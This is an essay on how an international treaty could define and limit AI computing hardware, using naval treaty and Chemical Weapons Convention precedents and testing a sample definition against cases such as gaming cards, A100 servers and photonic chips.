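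Standard displacement was the weight of the complete ship with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Without this definition, each navy could have weighed its ships at whatever load suited it. Because fuel didn't count, a navy that needed long-range ships also didn't have to give up guns or armour to carry the extra fuel.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set no limit on the number of ships below 10,000 tons. All five navies soon built cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, so the lower limit for capital ships became the standard size for cruisers. The first American ones were about 900 tons lighter than allowed because their designers had been careful to save weight. Several Japanese ones were well over the limit, and the treaty provided for no inspections to check their weight.

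The 1922 definition of an aircraft carrier also had a gap, because it covered only ships above 10,000 tons. Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons so that it wouldn't count toward Japan's carrier total. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the gap by defining a carrier according to its function, "whatever its displacement" (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps). Japan then had no reason to keep the ship small, and added a second hangar.

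The 1930 treaty also divided cruisers by gun calibre. Japan built the four *Mogami*-class ships with 6.1-inch guns, which put them in the lighter group, but designed them to take 8-inch guns, which it fitted in 1939 and 1940 after leaving the treaty system. A chip whose maker has switched off part of its arithmetic is a similar case, so a definition should count any speed that the owner or manufacturer could restore.

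The powers scrapped dozens of large ships and laid down hardly any new battleships for a decade, so designing to the limit doesn't mean that the limit failed. But when drafters choose a number, they should work out the most dangerous thing that someone could build just below it, because some buyers will want that.

### Measuring a cluster

Adding up the capacity of linked chips keeps manufacturers from avoiding the definition by splitting one fast chip into several slow ones, but only if small chips count toward the total. The naval treaty also limited total tonnage, but it left ships below 10,000 tons out of the sum, so the limit didn't stop the cruisers.

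If a definition uses a total across devices, somebody has to decide which devices to count together. Chips working on the same job can be in different countries, and inspectors may have no way to see the connection. Counting every device at a site is easier to check, but it adds together hundreds of office computers that never share any work.

The treaty could measure each chip's speed by the highest of several counts, as the MIRI draft does for training runs. Owners could then no longer lower a cluster's score by choosing a convenient number format. But a chip's score may then come from its least useful mode. Nvidia's A100 can perform 4,992 trillion operations per second on single bits, a mode that hardly anyone uses for training. If a treaty capped clusters at 15,840 trillion operations per second in any format, four A100s would exceed the cap, although they have little more than the TPP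 of one H100.

Limits on memory and bandwidth catch chips like the H20, which are slow at arithmetic but good at running large models. The second London treaty of 1936 also used additional criteria. It defined a minor war vessel as a ship of 100 to 2,000 tons, but excluded any ship that had a gun above 6.1 inches, could launch torpedoes or was designed for more than 20 knots (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Because any one of these features disqualified a ship, a designer couldn't gain by trading one for another.

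Under a functional test, though, a limit on memory size can cover ordinary servers. A database server with two terabytes of memory counts as AI hardware because it can run a language model, if slowly. It also has more memory than the 1,280 gigabytes in sixteen H100s, so a treaty that set its limit at that level would treat the single server as a covered cluster. A limit on how fast devices can read their memory avoids most of this problem, because ordinary servers read theirs much more slowly than accelerators do.

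A treaty can use a measured benchmark to cover chips that have no published performance rating or a false one. The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a factory's production capacity is a useful model. Capacity is the amount the plant can produce under conditions optimised for maximum output, "as demonstrated by one or more test-runs". If there is no test-run figure, the theoretical design capacity applies.

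For chips, the important word in the definition is "optimised", because a chip running an ordinary AI service may reach only a third of its peak speed. Even a well-run test can miss a chip's fastest mode. A treaty that used the highest of the measured, advertised and design speeds would leave a manufacturer less to gain from hiding a fast mode. This would require a testing laboratory that both governments trust, a supply of sample chips and frequent repeat tests.

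### Declaration at the factory

Manufacturers could declare chips before anyone can sell, hide or relabel them. The MIRI draft starts monitoring at fabrication and follows the logic chips and fast memory through testing, packaging and assembly. Factories that nobody can monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Monitoring from fabrication would cover chips that never appear in sales records because a company makes them for its own data centres.

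AI chips are harder for factory inspectors to identify than missiles were. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors can learn much less from a chip's outward appearance. They suggest recognising today's AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their matrix circuits. That would work for an H100, but gaming cards use another type of memory, Groq's first chip keeps its memory on the die, and an optical processor may have no conventional matrix circuits.

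The declaration should therefore cover more than recognised AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention is again a precedent, since its verification also extends to plants making certain organic chemicals not listed in any of the treaty's schedules, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC). A chip treaty could require a short declaration for every large processing die and reserve detailed monitoring for the fast ones.

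Declaring chips at the factory does not cover the millions already sold, and it depends on the countries with factories joining the treaty. Manufacturers would also have to trust the agency with designs worth billions of dollars.

### Who may change the wording

Even a broad definition contains numbers and test methods that will go out of date. The procedures for changing them range from one official's decision to the consent of every member:

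| Procedure | Whose agreement it needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention | A majority of all members with no vote against, then ratification by every country that voted in favour | No upper limit |
| Change to the convention's list of chemicals | A council recommendation with no objection from any member, or else a decision of the members' conference | About a year without an objection; 600 days for the Novichoks |
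| New naval treaty | All five powers | Eight years for the definition of a carrier |
| Ordinary change under the MIRI draft | The technical agency, with a veto for the United States and China | No set period |
| Emergency change under the MIRI draft | The agency's Director-General | The same day, but it lapses after 30 days without the council's approval |
| US export rule | One government | The same day, once officials have written it |

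*Article XV Amendments*, the US government's copy of the article, sets out the two procedures for amending the Chemical Weapons Convention. The faster one is only for administrative and technical changes to the annexes. It can still take 360 days: up to 90 for the council to make a recommendation, up to 90 for members to object, and 180 between members receiving notice of an approved change and the change taking effect.

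A single objection sends the proposal to the next conference. If Russia had not objected in April 2019, the Novichok families would have been in Schedule 1 by about mid-October of that year. The objection delayed the change by nearly eight months, although Russia eventually joined the consensus. As a result, the change had the consent of the country that many members held responsible for the attack, and that would have been well placed to reject a list imposed on it.

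The OPCW used the 180 days of notice to issue guidance on what each country would have to declare (OPCW 2020). But Costanzi and Koblentz point out that members would not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled by then. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks were developed. If a computing treaty gave six months' notice of a lower cap, owners could use that time to split up their clusters.

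Immediate changes can also put existing owners out of compliance. Suppose a company legally owns twelve H100s and the Director-General cuts the cap from sixteen H100-equivalents to eight. The company would need time to declare the chips or move them into a monitored facility. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for the original declarations but sets no period for an emergency change. If the same 120 days applied, the change could lapse three months before anyone had to comply.

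Even an agreed date may not settle when a rule applies. The OPCW set 7 June 2020 as the date for all members, but Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 for Canada. That eight-month difference would matter to a company facing prosecution.

Negotiators can also agree in advance to automatic changes. The 1936 naval treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the 1922 signatories failed to accept it by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose. The United States had designed its next battleships to allow a switch to the larger guns, but Britain needed its ships sooner and had already settled on 14-inch guns. A computing treaty could lower its cap by a fixed formula when tests show that algorithms have improved. Every party would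 have consented to the formula, though they would probably argue about the tests.

A functional definition makes some of this easier, because it already includes most new devices and only the numbers have to change quickly. The treaty itself could contain the ban and the functional test, so that changing either would require a full amendment. Rating methods, examples and number formats could go in an annex that the agency can revise unless a government objects. Emergency powers could be limited to making thresholds stricter, so that no single official could legalise a larger cluster for a government's rival. The slow procedure would then apply where consent matters most.

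### A sample definition

The following text is an illustration and does not come from any published draft. It combines the choices above and bases its limits on the capacity of sixteen H100s.

> 1. AI hardware is any device that someone could configure to train or run an AI model, whatever its manufacturing process, physical principle or marketed purpose. The annex gives examples and is not exhaustive.
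> 2. The speed of a device is the highest number of operations per second that it can perform in any number format of 4 bits or more, without skipping zeros. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, and an operation on more than 16 bits counts in proportion to its bit length. The highest of the advertised, design and measured speeds applies. Hardware that works in another way is rated by the number of ordinary 8-bit operations per second needed for the same result.
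> 3. Devices form a covered cluster if they share a site or work on one task, and if together they exceed either 15,840 trillion operations per second or 54 terabytes per second of bandwidth to memory outside the processing die.
> 4. Until the agency has rated a new type of device, any group of such devices with more than 8,000 square millimetres of processing dies is a covered cluster.
> 5. The size of a training run is the number of multiplications and additions in it. Those on more than 16 bits count in proportion to their bit length.
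> 6. Manufacturers declare every new type of device, and the number made, before any leave the factory.

The 8,000 square millimetres in the fourth clause are about the area of ten H100 dies. The table applies the text to five cases, with 10²⁴ operations as the limit for a training run:

| Case | What the definition counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A café with ten RTX 5090 gaming cards | 16,760 trillion operations per second in FP4 | Covered |
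| Two servers with eight A100s each | 19,968 trillion operations per second in INT4 | Covered |
| Twenty in-house chips without a data sheet, each with a die of 600 square millimetres | 12,000 square millimetres of unrated dies | Covered until rated |
| A training run with 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, all in 4 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Twenty photonic processors like Lightmatter's | 1,310 trillion operations per second | Not covered once rated |

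The definition is too strict for the A100s. At half of peak speed in FP16, the two servers would need nearly 13 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. They are covered only because the A100 has a fast 4-bit integer mode, which buyers use to run finished models, if they use it at all. The H100 has no such mode, so a group of H100s is covered only if it has at least nine chips. The definition therefore covers sixteen A100s, which have a third of the TPP of sixteen H100s, but not eight H100s.

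The agency would have to test what each circuit can do. If it counted only formats that have proved useful in training, it would include FP4 but leave out INT4, even though these can be two names for the same circuit. A list of approved names would therefore reopen a gap that the definition was meant to close.

Ten gaming cards are a harder case. By TPP they equal only about four H100s, and the links between them are slow. But in FP4 they could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in a little under four years at half their peak speed. Whether the café should have to register depends on how well such cards train in 4 bits, and nobody has yet published a large training run of that kind.

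For the in-house chips, the presumption works well at first, because the company has to declare them even if no one knows their speed. But the rating they later receive could be too low. Suppose each chip performs 495 trillion operations per second in an ordinary AI service but has a peak of 1,500 trillion, as Huawei's figures imply for the 910C. The twenty chips together would be rated at 9,900 trillion using the first figure and 30,000 trillion using the second. The cluster stays covered only if the company discloses the peak speed or the inspectors' test gets close to it.

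The 4-bit run is illegal, even though it achieves only what 0.8 to 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations would achieve in 16 bits. This is slightly unfair, but a developer can avoid the problem by training in 16 bits. Weighting each operation by its estimated usefulness would be fairer, but the estimates are still changing too fast to use.

The definition treats the photonic processors about right. The count is now the same whether their numbers have 8 or 16 bits. Until the agency rates them, a laboratory with twenty would have to declare them if their dies averaged more than 400 square millimetres. An optical computer that settles continuously on an answer would be harder to rate. The number of 8-bit operations needed for the same result depends on which digital method the agency compares it with, and switching to a method that needed fewer operations would lower the score of an unchanged machine.

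The definition overreaches most with office laptops, which aren't in the table. Microsoft requires laptops sold under its "Copilot+" label to have an AI processor that performs at least 40 trillion operations per second. An office with 400 of them exceeds the cap and would have to register, even if its staff only use them for e-mail. The presumption makes this worse, since a shop with a hundred phones of a new type could be a covered cluster until the agency had rated the phone's processor. The definition would need exemptions for personal devices in ordinary use, and each exemption would need a limit to prevent anyone from building a large cluster out of exempt laptops.

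The definition also does a poor job of enforcing the limit on modifying existing models. Eight H100s, which it leaves undeclared, could exceed the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ operations in about five months at half speed. Negotiators would have to cut the cap tenfold, to 1,584 trillion operations per second, to extend that time to four years, and a single RTX 5090 would exceed the lower cap because it performs 1,676 trillion operations per second in FP4.
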